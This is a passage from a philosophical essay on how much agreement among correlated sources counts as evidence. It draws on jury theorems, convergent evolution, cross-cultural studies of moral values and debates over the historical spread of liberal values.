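When c is 0.01 or more, three endorsements are weaker evidence for H than one. Even if H were true, three doubtful settlements would rarely agree without a common cause, so their agreement is mainly evidence of one. If c is 0.2 and the prior probability of H is 0.5, the probability of a common cause rises to 0.99 once all three have endorsed the same life.

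A refusal can therefore make the other endorsements stronger evidence. If two settlements endorse the life and the third refuses, no common cause forced all three to agree, and the ratio is 9.3 whatever the value of c. But real influences seldom work on everyone. A tradition might win over nine settlements in ten, in which case one refusal would make a common cause less likely but not rule it out.

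c covers only influences that favour the value being assessed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the designers followed one tradition, and that this tradition was equally likely to favour any of twenty ways of life. Then the chance that it led all three settlements to this one is 0.01, which raises the ceiling to about 100. The three settlements' actual ratio is still only about 1.2, because g is so small.

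Agreement is much stronger evidence if the settlements' reliability is shared, like the brothers' honesty, because this raises g from 0.003 to slightly more than 0.1. With a c of 0.01, three endorsements then have a ratio of about 11. Agreement would now be unsurprising if people everywhere can recognise a good life, or if something unrelated to its goodness influenced them all. The weight of the agreement depends mostly on how probable the first explanation is compared with the second.

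### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a simpler way to discount correlated observations, which they developed for surveys. Interviewing several people in each village saves travel, but neighbours often give similar answers, so each extra interview adds less information. Lynn and Gabler discuss an expression that the statistician Leslie Kish used in 1965 for the resulting loss of precision. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information:

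n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Fifty populations with an average correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.2 independent ones. As the number of populations grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the average correlation, so at this correlation it never exceeds about 3.3.

The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, and only approximates the weight of evidence for a hypothesis H. Populations that track the truth will agree on many questions because they are right, and an outsider should not discount this agreement. The relevant correlation is the one that remains after conditioning on whether H is true.

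Average correlation also doesn't show how the dependence arises. For example, fifty populations might each have a 0.5 probability of endorsing a value, regardless of the truth. In one scenario, there is a 30 percent chance that all fifty follow a single source, which tossed a coin to decide whether to endorse the value. Otherwise, each population tosses its own coin. In a second scenario, each population independently has a 55 percent chance of following the source and otherwise tosses its own coin. The average correlation is about 0.3 in both. But all fifty endorse the value about 15 percent of the time in the first scenario and only about once in 685,000 times in the second, because it is almost certain that some populations will toss their own coins.

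For comparison, 3.2 independent populations would all endorse the value about 11 percent of the time. The formula therefore approximates the effect of the all-or-nothing influence reasonably well, but that of the piecemeal influence very poorly. Kaniovski (2008) gives another reason not to rely on correlation alone. He proved that in one model positive correlation makes a jury less likely to be right, but he also found a family of probability distributions for which correlation makes no difference.

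### What jury theorems prove about correlated voters

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the best-known argument that agreement among many fallible people is good evidence. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time would reach the correct verdict with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They regard this as a reason to doubt the theorem's assumptions, since that level of accuracy would make modern democracies practically infallible on such questions.

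Later theorems allow for some dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues in which voters copy an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose voters who think for themselves are right 60 percent of the time, and the leader is wrong. A large group will still outvote him if fewer than one in six voters copy him, because more than half of the votes will then be correct. If more than one in six copy him, the majority will almost certainly be wrong too.

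Dietrich and Spiekermann credit the political scientist Krishna Ladha with showing that shared information and other common causes typically make votes correlated even when jurors don't influence each other. In 1992, Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation is low enough. For a very large group of voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the average correlation has to be below about 0.03 to guarantee that the majority does at least as well as a single voter. If they are each right 80 percent of the time, it can be as high as 0.14.

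To deal with shared causes, Dietrich and Spiekermann condition on the whole decision problem, which is the correct answer together with every circumstance that influences more than one voter. For the economists, this means holding fixed the published figures, the accepted theories and the weather. Their opinions are then usually independent, as long as no economist influences another. The spies are an exception. The correct answer in their case depends on what each spy saw separately, so conditioning on it connects their opinions.

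Once we hold the circumstances fixed, however, we can no longer assume that each voter is probably right. Economists may be right about most recessions and still be wrong about one for which all the figures are misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, for an average of 0.74. A very large group is nearly always right about the easy problems and nearly always wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time, less often than a single voter.

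They therefore replace Condorcet's assumption with a weaker one, that voters are at least as likely to face a problem on which they do better than chance by a given amount as one on which they do worse by the same amount. Under this assumption, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but as groups grow, their probability of being right approaches a limit that can be below 1. That limit is the proportion of problems that are easy, meaning voters do better than chance on them, plus half the proportion on which voters do exactly as well as chance. If 80 percent of problems are easy and voters do worse than chance on the rest, even an enormous group will be right only about 80 percent of the time.

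The same remedy works for the settlements. If an outsider knows that all three designers could secure approval for any life they chose, the endorsements are conditionally independent but provide no evidence, because each has a background rate of 1. If she knows that no designer had this power and that nothing else connects the settlements, she can multiply their ratios as before. In practice she doesn't know which is true, so she has to average the probabilities of agreement over both possibilities, as in the table above.

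Conditioning can help the outsider decide what to investigate, although it does not recover the evidence that a common cause removed. With a c of 0.01, finding a fourth settlement that agrees would lower the ratio from 1.3 to 1.04. Historical research that reduced c to 0.001 would raise the ratio for the original three to 3.7. She should therefore find out who taught the designers and which settlements failed before she looks for another contented one.

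### When similar sources are better than varied ones

Scientists commonly assume that, other things being equal, varied sources confirm a hypothesis more strongly than similar ones. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions in which several results from one instrument support a hypothesis more than the same results from several independent instruments. They developed this analysis in a 2003 book.

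In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. Suppose a device has a 10 percent chance of working, and a broken one reports a positive result 5 percent of the time. Positive results from two separate devices have a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. Two positive results from the same device have a ratio of about 45, because a broken device would rarely give a positive result twice in a row. The repeated result is therefore good evidence that the device works, and if it works, the hypothesis is true. The same effect made shared reliability helpful at low background rates. More generally, let t be the chance that a device works and b the chance that a broken one gives a positive result. Two positive results are stronger evidence when they come from one device than from two whenever 2b + t/(1 − t) is less than 1.

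Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to the assumption that unreliable sources are random. An unreliable source may instead be biased, like a device that always reads "positive". A second positive result from the same device then adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 3.2, so two separate devices are better after all. Claveau found that the comparison becomes more complicated when sources are partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) adds that in both models an unreliable instrument's results do not depend on whether the hypothesis is true, whereas its own model treats unreliability differently.

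Settlements whose designers followed the same tradition are more like the biased device. A curriculum that instils approval in one settlement will probably do so in others, so an outsider learns little from seeing it succeed again. Settlements are more like the random device when they share only a doubtful human capacity for reflection and nobody steered them towards a particular answer, as with the rule about injuries.

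### Why scientists can share causes and still confirm one another

When ten laboratories agree on the boiling point of a liquid, their agreement is excellent evidence, even though physicists learn from the same textbooks, buy instruments from the same manufacturers and have the same kind of brain. One could therefore object that if shared causes weakened agreement this much, nobody's agreement would be worth anything.

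Physicists' shared training makes them likely to agree, but it doesn't determine what they agree on. If the liquid boiled at 90 degrees instead of 80, the same training would lead them to agree on 90. A shared cause weakens the evidence when it would produce the same agreement even if the claim were false, and c is the probability that it would. This probability would be high if all ten laboratories had bought thermometers that the manufacturer calibrated against a faulty standard. Physicists can check for this by putting the thermometers in melting ice or measuring the temperature another way.

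A common cause can even connect people's opinions with the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made the poisoning possible and makes the jurors suspect it, so their opinions are connected with his guilt although his guilt did not cause them. Human nature could be such a cause in the settlements. If people need company and rest, this may explain both why a life with shared child-rearing and short days is good for them and why they approve of it. Their approval would then be evidence for H. One settlement would be nearly as informative as three, though the other two would help show that the approval did not depend on one designer's methods.

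To estimate c, an outsider can ask whether the same methods would have won approval for a much worse life, which she can investigate without knowing whether H is true. One of the designers might have used the same lessons elsewhere to try to make people glad to live under a cruel overseer. If the lessons had worked, she would have good reason to think that they produce approval of almost anything. If the people had rebelled, the three settlements' approval would deserve more weight.

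## Common ancestry in species and human societies

Human societies are the nearest real counterpart to the three settlements. Hundreds of them have raised children under different religions, laws and ways of making a living, and anthropologists have recorded what many of them value. But they all descend from the same ancestors, and many took customs from the same neighbours. Evolutionary biologists face a similar difficulty when they want to know whether a trait found in several species arose separately in each. Their answers also help in thinking about values.

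### Repeated evolution as a natural experiment

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "the tape of life" to an early period and letting it run again. He thought evolution would take a radically different course. Nobody can run this experiment, but many traits have evolved more than once, which biologists call convergent evolution. Ichthyosaurs (marine reptiles) and dolphins (mammals) both evolved flippers, for example. Gould's critics treat such repeats as natural experiments, in which researchers compare cases that already differ instead of creating the difference themselves. If evolution keeps producing the same trait from different starting points, the trait is probably not an accident of one lineage's history.

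Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, accept this reasoning but think Gould's critics have applied it carelessly. One of their examples is the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which other researchers had presented as a model natural experiment. The lizards evolved similar forms on separate islands to suit the same small habitats. The sea kept the populations apart, but they all began with nearly the same developmental system, so the similarity may only reflect which forms that system produces easily. Settlements could likewise resemble each other because their designers, though they never met, had all studied with the same teacher.

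Powell and Mariscal call a case "Gouldian repetition" if selection has acted repeatedly on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. Gould's view predicts such cases, so they are not evidence against it. Only the remaining cases, which they call true convergence, suggest that a trait would appear again if life's early history had been different.

A trait can evolve many times and still depend on chance or shared ancestry. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but if ants are a fluke, a rerun of evolution would have no ants to mimic. Flowers adapted to hummingbirds have evolved nearly 20 times, but only within narrow groups of plants. Powell and Mariscal argue that a few repeats in lineages that develop very differently are better evidence than many repeats among close relatives.

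They judge a repeated trait by its specificity, its independence and its scope, meaning how common the conditions it depends on are. Specificity matters because vague traits recur easily. Squid and sharks are both streamlined, as any fast swimmer is likely to be, but they have little else in common. A drum-like ear is more specific. It has evolved more than 20 times in insects, and vertebrates have a similar ear that develops in a radically different way.

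How independently two species evolved a similar trait depends on how much the developmental machinery they both inherited contributed to it. Biologists often estimate independence from how distantly related the species are, but this can overstate it, because distant relatives may still share ancient genes that serve the same function. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that similar traits have often evolved in different groups through separate mutations in the same genes.

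### Eyes and their shared genes

Camera-type eyes, which have a lens and a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs and several other groups. Powell and Mariscal count them among the strongest evidence against Gould. However, all known animal eyes rely on some of the same genes during development. One of these, Pax-6, triggers eye formation in both vertebrates and arthropods, the group that includes insects. The common ancestor of nearly all animals with a left and a right side seems to have had both cell types that animals use to detect light. One could therefore suspect that eyes are another case of Gouldian repetition.

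Powell and Mariscal think common ancestry may not explain the similarities between vertebrate and squid eyes. The animals' common ancestor probably had no complex eyes, so they did not simply inherit them. More importantly, the gene Pax-6 starts eye development but does not determine the features that make the eyes alike. When biologists activated the mouse version of the gene in fruit flies in 1995, the flies grew extra fly eyes, not mouse eyes. A gene that triggers such different eyes can't explain why vertebrates and squid both have a lens in front of a retina. The laws of optics explain this better, since few arrangements can form an image.

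The light-sensitive cells are harder to assess. If they evolved only once, that might have been luck, or they might have been likely to evolve sooner or later. Powell and Mariscal leave this open and conclude that complex eyes would probably evolve again in a world that already had light-sensitive cells. This is a weaker claim than that complex eyes would evolve wherever there is life.

We can ask the same question about human moral psychology. People everywhere may inherit a readiness to learn their group's rules and resent anyone who breaks them. This readiness would be like Pax-6, in that it would explain why every society has a morality but not why their moralities share particular rules, so agreement on a particular rule would still be informative. An inherited fondness for one's own children, by contrast, favours a particular answer. If all societies agree that parents owe more to their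 own children than to strangers, that fondness would probably have led them to agree even if the claim were false.

### What other lineages might have valued

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin raised the possibility that other species would have other moralities. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Michael Ruse uses a similar idea to argue against moral realism. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) quotes his suggestion that we might have evolved to think we should hate our neighbours when we really should love them.

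Hopster explains that some philosophers see this as a worry about safety. A belief is safe if the same person, forming beliefs in a similar way, would not get the matter wrong in any nearby possible world. Many epistemologists think that knowledge requires safety. It is difficult to say which worlds are nearby, but Hopster suggests that we could include those that might easily evolve if someone replayed Gould's tape. Evidence about convergent evolution would then bear on whether our moral beliefs are safe.

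Mogensen (2014) thinks that the usual debunking arguments from natural selection fail. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* instead bases its debunking argument on what he calls phyletic contingency, the claim that our moral outlook reflects arbitrary facts about our ancestry.

He compares it to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tail fins and fish have vertical ones, although horizontal fins give whales no special advantage where they live. The whales' ancestors were land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and selection adapted this movement to swimming. The fins are useful, but only ancestry explains why they are horizontal. Similarly, a morality could be useful to a species while its details depend on the kind of animal the species evolved from.

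Mogensen develops this into an argument about disagreement. If a careful and well-informed person disagrees with us about a moral question, we may have reason to be less confident. Contingency suggests that many such people, descended from other animals, could have existed and disagreed with us after equally careful thought. Agreement among human societies doesn't remove this worry, because they all belong to the lineage whose values are in question.

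Suppose we met an intelligent species descended from an octopus-like animal, and its members also thought it wrong to abandon the injured. Primate ancestry couldn't explain their agreement with us, so the agreement would be a good reply to Mogensen, at least on that point, but a poor one to Street, who argues that moral judgements spread because of the behaviour they led to. Biologists regard convergence as evidence that a trait is useful. If two lineages arrived at the same rule, the rule probably helps intelligent animals live together, and it could do so without being correct.

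Values differ from eyes in this respect. An eye is useful because it responds to light, so when eyes evolve repeatedly, we can be confident that light exists. We could treat the octopuses' agreement as evidence that the rule is correct only if we had some reason to think that rules that help animals live together also tend to be correct. Many people find this plausible, but it is a moral assumption that the octopuses' agreement does not support.

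Rachell Powell has since extended the study of convergence to minds. In the 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell argues that complex minds evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs, and later looked for counterparts of human norms in insect colonies. Honeybee workers, for example, eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so nearly all the colony's young come from the queen. If we count this as enforcing a norm, bees and humans have converged on acting against those who exploit the group, but not on what counts as exploitation, since few human societies would object to an ordinary member having children.

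### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have worried about common ancestry since the nineteenth century. Edward Tylor compared the marriage and descent customs of about 350 societies to find which occurred together more often than expected by chance. In the discussion printed with Tylor's 1889 paper, Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have got their customs from a common source, in which case Tylor was counting copies of one original as separate cases.

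Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because Polynesians settled both. Neighbouring societies with unrelated languages can also become alike because ideas travel between them and they share a climate.

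One remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample contains 186 cultures, which anthropologists selected to avoid close relatives. This reduces the number of copied customs but can't eliminate them, and it leaves fewer societies to study. Another remedy is to borrow the methods biologists use for related species. A family tree of languages shows roughly which societies descend from a common ancestor, so researchers can give less weight to a custom that several descendants may have inherited from it. Because a language tree misses borrowing between neighbours, researchers can also allow for the geographical distance between societies.

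Claessens and colleagues checked how often researchers who compare nations take such precautions by examining the 100 most-cited studies of this kind, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 8 percent of the articles on values included any analysis that controlled for shared location or ancestry, compared with 42 percent of those on economic development.

They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but neighbouring nations tended to be alike. An ordinary analysis should produce a false connection about 5 percent of the time. When the resemblance between neighbours was strong, the rate rose to as much as 77 percent. Common remedies, such as controlling for latitude, still left it above 50 percent. When the resemblance came from shared cultural ancestry instead, the rate reached 36 percent. They also reanalysed twelve published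 findings with controls for geographical and linguistic closeness, and half of the results became compatible with no connection.

Wolfer and Koplenig, in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, argue that the method Claessens and colleagues recommend did well in the simulations only because of leakage, which usually means that a model has information it would not have in practice. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and colleagues reply that the usual controls perform badly whether or not anyone has found a better one. This dispute over methods doesn't affect their finding that nations' values are related. For one widely used measure, which contrasts survival values with self-expression values, shared cultural ancestry accounted for roughly 80 percent of the differences between nations.

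These remedies work best when societies differ. Suppose there are eight societies on a language tree. If four of them have a custom and the closest relative of each does not, the custom probably arose or spread several times. If all eight have it, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it too, and the tree gives no evidence that it arose again. A value found in every human society might therefore have a single origin, older than any language family that linguists can reconstruct. Its survival in deserts, forests and cities would still show that people can live by it under many conditions, but it would not show that sixty societies had each discovered it.

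### Cooperative values in sixty societies

The best-known evidence for universal values comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which proposes that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Relatives can gain by helping each other, for example, and rivals can avoid a harmful fight by letting whoever had a thing first keep it. The paper uses game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicts that people everywhere will regard them as good.

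To test this, they used an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. From six regions, they used a sample of 60 societies that its compilers had designed to reduce Galton's problem. At least one professional ethnographer had lived in each society for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

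Of the 962 moral judgements collected, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in the Pacific, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people were recorded as approving of respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 (90%) |
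| Helping family | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 (72%) |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) |

Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that had been written about more, so ethnographers had probably left some values out. A value's absence from the record therefore does not necessarily mean that the society disapproved of it. The researchers found no society that regarded any of the behaviours as bad overall, and the values were about equally common in all six regions.

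The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons unrelated to ancestry. The coders counted any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. The third coder often disagreed with the others about whether a paragraph contained a value at all, especially when the value was fairness, and the coders settled these cases by discussion. But they never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative, so a stricter procedure would probably have produced fewer observations rather than more exceptions. Another possible common cause is the ethnographers, many of whom had similar training and may have noticed and praised the same things.

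Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They compiled lists of words that express each of the seven values or its violation, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and removed irrelevant words by hand. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The computer's results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for the researchers to consider the method valid.

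The larger sample makes it less likely that the first study missed a society with very different values, but it adds much less evidence that the shared values are correct. The 196 additional societies come from the same archive, and including all of them loses the spacing that made the original sixty partly independent. The effective number of independent sources may have hardly increased.

### Agreement on values and disagreement on rules

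The seven values are also very general. Under reciprocity, Curry and colleagues counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises. A society that demanded revenge and one that demanded forgiveness would therefore count as agreeing. Earlier surveys they cite show how much societies differ on revenge. One found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it. Another found that 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a kin group to take vengeance, and 38 of them considered it a duty.

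Unlike the three settlements, which shared an unplanned rule about injuries, the sixty societies agree only that people should respond to injuries and favours in some fitting way. Any lasting society probably has to teach something like that, so the background rate is high and the agreement carries less weight. When we describe the values in enough detail to lower the background rate, much of the agreement disappears.

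Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies rank the values differently, with family coming before the group in some and after it in others, although their method could not measure this. In a comment printed with the study, the philosopher David Wong notes that such conflicts can arise within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct solution.

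Even people in the same culture can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Another comment, by the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. Both players would presumably have said that fairness is good, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

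Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, asked people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, to judge stories about wrongs such as theft and physical harm, and varied whether the person in the story had acted deliberately. People in every society paid some attention to intentions and excuses, whose importance philosophers often take for granted, but they did so to very different degrees and for different kinds of wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy emphasis on intention in large industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

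This is compatible with the results from the sixty societies, because people can agree that theft is wrong and disagree about how much to blame someone who took the wrong bag by mistake. But it also shows that a shared human psychology leaves room for disagreement on important questions. If societies from unrelated traditions did agree in detail about when an accident excuses a wrong, we could not easily dismiss their agreement as something human nature guarantees.

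### Agreement that human nature would produce anyway

Curry and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to discount the agreement they found. In their view, evolution gave people several specific adaptations for cooperation, not just a general ability to learn their society's rules. If so, common inheritance shapes what people value, such as fondness for their children, more than Pax-6 shapes eyes. Living together also creates the same problems everywhere. A society in which nobody helped relatives or respected other people's possessions might not survive long enough for ethnographers to study it.

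In a third comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions that some of his utilitarian friends deny that kinship has any special moral weight. Curry and colleagues reply that such views are outliers. This is relevant to their theory about what most people value, but it does not show that the utilitarians are wrong. The utilitarians can agree that nearly every society praises loyalty to kin and explain this by natural selection.

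Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that human nature and the needs of group life would lead every society to praise loyalty to kin even if the utilitarians were right. The likelihood ratio of the agreement then can't exceed about 1.4, whether 60 societies agree or 256. Someone who was undecided, at 50 percent, should therefore move to at most 59 percent.

A defender of the seven values could reply, as with the settlements, that human nature also determines what is good for people. This is a reasonable argument for cooperation in general, but it rests on what we know about human needs and hardly depends on how many societies anthropologists have studied.

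It is also less convincing for some of the seven values than for others. Approval of group loyalty included siding with one's own group in a dispute, and deference meant obeying chiefs and elders. The same human nature that leads people to value caring for a sick relative has led many societies to make vengeance a duty. An outsider who learned this would have some reason to think the process can lead people to approve of bad rules as well as good ones.

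Agreement on values that go against these loyalties, such as equal treatment for strangers or freedom from the authority of one's elders, would be harder to explain in this way. People in many countries have moved towards such values over the past few centuries, and Huemer believes they did so because the values are correct.

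## Competing explanations of the worldwide shift to liberal values

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that agreement supports a claim only when the best explanation of the agreement is that the claim is true. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, quotes Williams's contrast between science and ethics. Scientists can hope to converge on an answer because the world is as the answer describes. Williams thought people might converge in ethics too, but he denied that the facts would explain their agreement.

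Williams's test is stricter than the likelihood ratios in earlier sections. The two methods agree that if liberal values would have spread just as widely had they been mistaken, their spread is no evidence for them. But suppose an outsider thinks that power and fashion probably spread these values, with a smaller chance that people adopted them after recognising their merits. The values then fail Williams's test, though their spread is still some evidence for them. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the values would have been to spread if they had no merits to recognise.

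As Hassan notes, Williams only asserted that ethics differs from science in this way. To show it, a critic has to describe other ways people could have come to agree.

### Agreement without good reasons

In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith used history to argue that ethics is like science. People once disagreed stubbornly about workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and moral argument helped to end those disputes. Smith inferred that people who reason well tend to agree, and that the best explanation for their agreement is that they are discovering moral truths that are far from obvious.

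Hassan replies that moral argument can end a dispute without anyone discovering anything. For Smith's purposes, at least one side has to hear a sound argument, recognise that it is sound and change its view for that reason. Hassan calls other routes to agreement arational. A good speaker can win with a bad argument. In one study, Chinese men aged 18 to 26 were more willing to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. People also dislike standing out. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room described the movement of a spot of light that was actually still. Their descriptions differed widely at first but became similar, though still wrong, when they had to give them in front of a group.

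Hassan also builds on the philosopher David Sobel's remark that people have often addressed moral arguments to those who were badly placed to object. When one people occupies another's land, the occupiers' norms come to dominate public institutions, and dissenters lose the means to pass on their views. The next generation may then sincerely agree with the occupiers, having hardly heard the other side.

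Any of these routes could have led people to liberal values, so Smith needs evidence about why people changed their minds, not only that they did. Huemer thinks the overall pattern of the changes provides that evidence.

### Huemer's argument from moral progress

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer defines liberalism broadly as recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly all moral philosophers now accept these commitments. Huemer argues that most societies in history did not, and that they have moved towards them on one issue after another.

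| Issue | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | In small societies without states, other people caused an estimated 10 to 30 percent of deaths | Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 |
| Torture | Courts tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others | Over four centuries, Europe and most of the world abolished torture |
| Slavery | Aristotle thought that people could justly go to war to capture slaves | Over two centuries, every country made slavery illegal |
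| Votes for women | Even democracies excluded women | This began to change around 1920 |
| Democracy | In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards | By 2010, when Huemer's data end, about half were |

He also counts the end of colonial empires as part of this shift. He thinks Britain had the power to keep its empire but gave it up because, unlike earlier conquerors, it had a conscience. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

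Huemer compares this history with the history of science. One ancient Egyptian account held that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois held that a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Most societies came to accept the same account of how the Earth formed as they learned of the evidence. If people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect early disagreement, slow refinement and eventual convergence in ethics too.

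On Huemer's account, people's ability to recognize moral truths could be weak. He accepts that emotions, genes and culture may almost entirely determine most people's moral beliefs, but he thinks that some people in every society are a little less biased than the rest. Even these people seldom see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but not atheists. But such reformers tend to be articulate and influential, and once they have changed society a little, a later generation can see a little further. A child who learns from her society that slavery is wrong can then know it in much the same way as she knows that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, by relying on a process that usually gets things right rather than working it out herself.

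### Why Huemer rejects evolution and culture as explanations

Debunking arguments usually appeal to evolution or culture. Huemer argues that neither explains the shift. Someone who thinks that moral values are biological adaptations has three options:

1. Liberal values have always helped people to leave descendants. In that case they should have spread during the two hundred thousand years before recorded history and not in the last few centuries.
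2. Liberal values do not help people to leave descendants. Evolution may then explain why people used to admire conquest, but not why they stopped. Huemer welcomes this result, because it discredits the older values and leaves the liberal ones alone.
3. Liberal values help now but did not in the past. Liberals would then have had more surviving children than their opponents in recent times. There is no reason to believe this, and genes could not have changed fast enough to turn Americans against segregation in the 1960s.

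The same genes might instead make people illiberal when life is hard and liberal when they are secure. Huemer objects that aristocrats were secure but oppressed everyone else. If the trigger is the prosperity of a whole society, natural selection could not have produced such a response, because nearly all our ancestors lived in poor societies.

Culture changes much faster than genes, but Huemer thinks that appealing to culture doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Random drift would not produce changes that continue for centuries, reach nearly every country and fit a single ethical outlook. We can find separate explanations for each change. For example, Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to win a war, and slavery may have suited farming better than industry. But if each change had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that slavery ended, women gained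 the vote and governments gave up torture in the same period.

### How countries and movements influenced one another

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, largely accepts that the shift happened but denies that it was a coincidence, because the changes involved influenced one another. The American movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, even when they did not support each other. Societies influenced one another too, through example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations and adopted it in 1948.

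Galton's problem applies to countries as well as tribes. Huemer's chart of abolition covers 49 countries, but far fewer populations decided the matter for themselves. The British Parliament passed one act in 1833 that ended slavery in most of the empire, and the French government did the same for its colonies in 1848. Britain also pressured independent states. From 1845 its navy seized Brazilian slave ships, eventually in Brazil's own ports, and Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1850. Later in the century, European powers cited the suppression of slavery as a reason for conquering much of Africa. Enslaved people in Haiti, by contrast, freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, but their desire for freedom can be explained without a moral discovery.

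Democracy often spread to several countries through a common cause. After the Second World War, the United States and its allies occupied Japan and West Germany and oversaw the writing of their new constitutions. Huemer points out that democracy reached about as many countries in the last twenty years of his data as in the previous two hundred. Many of the recent democracies had been part of the Soviet Union or under its control, so its collapse accounts for a large share of them. Several then had to meet the European Union's democratic conditions to join.

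If diffusion explains the shift, countries should become liberal soon after the neighbours, rulers and trading partners that influence them, whatever their own citizens have been arguing about. Huemer's account does not predict this timing. He can fairly reply that scientific knowledge also spreads by contact, since most countries did not discover for themselves that germs cause disease, and nobody doubts the theory for that reason. But the evidence for germ theory comes from experiments, and the number of countries that teach it adds very little. If liberal values spread by contact, the evidence for them has to come from the people who first worked them out and from later adopters who were free to reject them.

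Hopster concedes that mutual influence explains why the changes went in the same direction but not why that direction was liberal. He offers several further explanations for the liberal direction.

### Economic change, war and consistency

One explanation is economic. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who found that people disputed the morality of slavery long before abolitionists had much success, and that abolitionists succeeded once the market economy and wage labour offered a workable alternative. On this explanation, abolition should follow the arrival of the alternative, even if the moral arguments are old. Huemer's account gives no particular reason why abolition came in the nineteenth century rather than five hundred years earlier.

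Huemer calls the link between industry and abolition speculative, but he could accept it. People who depend on slaves have a strong motive to find slavery acceptable, so an alternative to slave labor would remove a source of bias and help them see that slavery is wrong, as a few critics already had. But any practice becomes easier to condemn once the economy no longer needs it, whether or not it is wrong.

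Hopster also thinks that societies learned from shared experience, above all from the world wars and Nazi rule. This explanation predicts sudden shifts after disasters, whereas Huemer describes small steps that add up over centuries. The human rights agreements after 1945 fit Hopster's explanation well. Huemer could answer that people who saw the results of Nazi doctrines were learning that the doctrines were wrong.

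Hopster partly agrees, since he says historical experience can teach people which norms lead to flourishing and which to suffering. He argues against moral realism, but liberal values could be correct by a standard that antirealists accept, such as what people would value on reflection. By that standard, learning from a catastrophe may well track the truth. It is less reliable when the winners decide what the lesson was, since German schools would have taught a different lesson if Germany had won the war.

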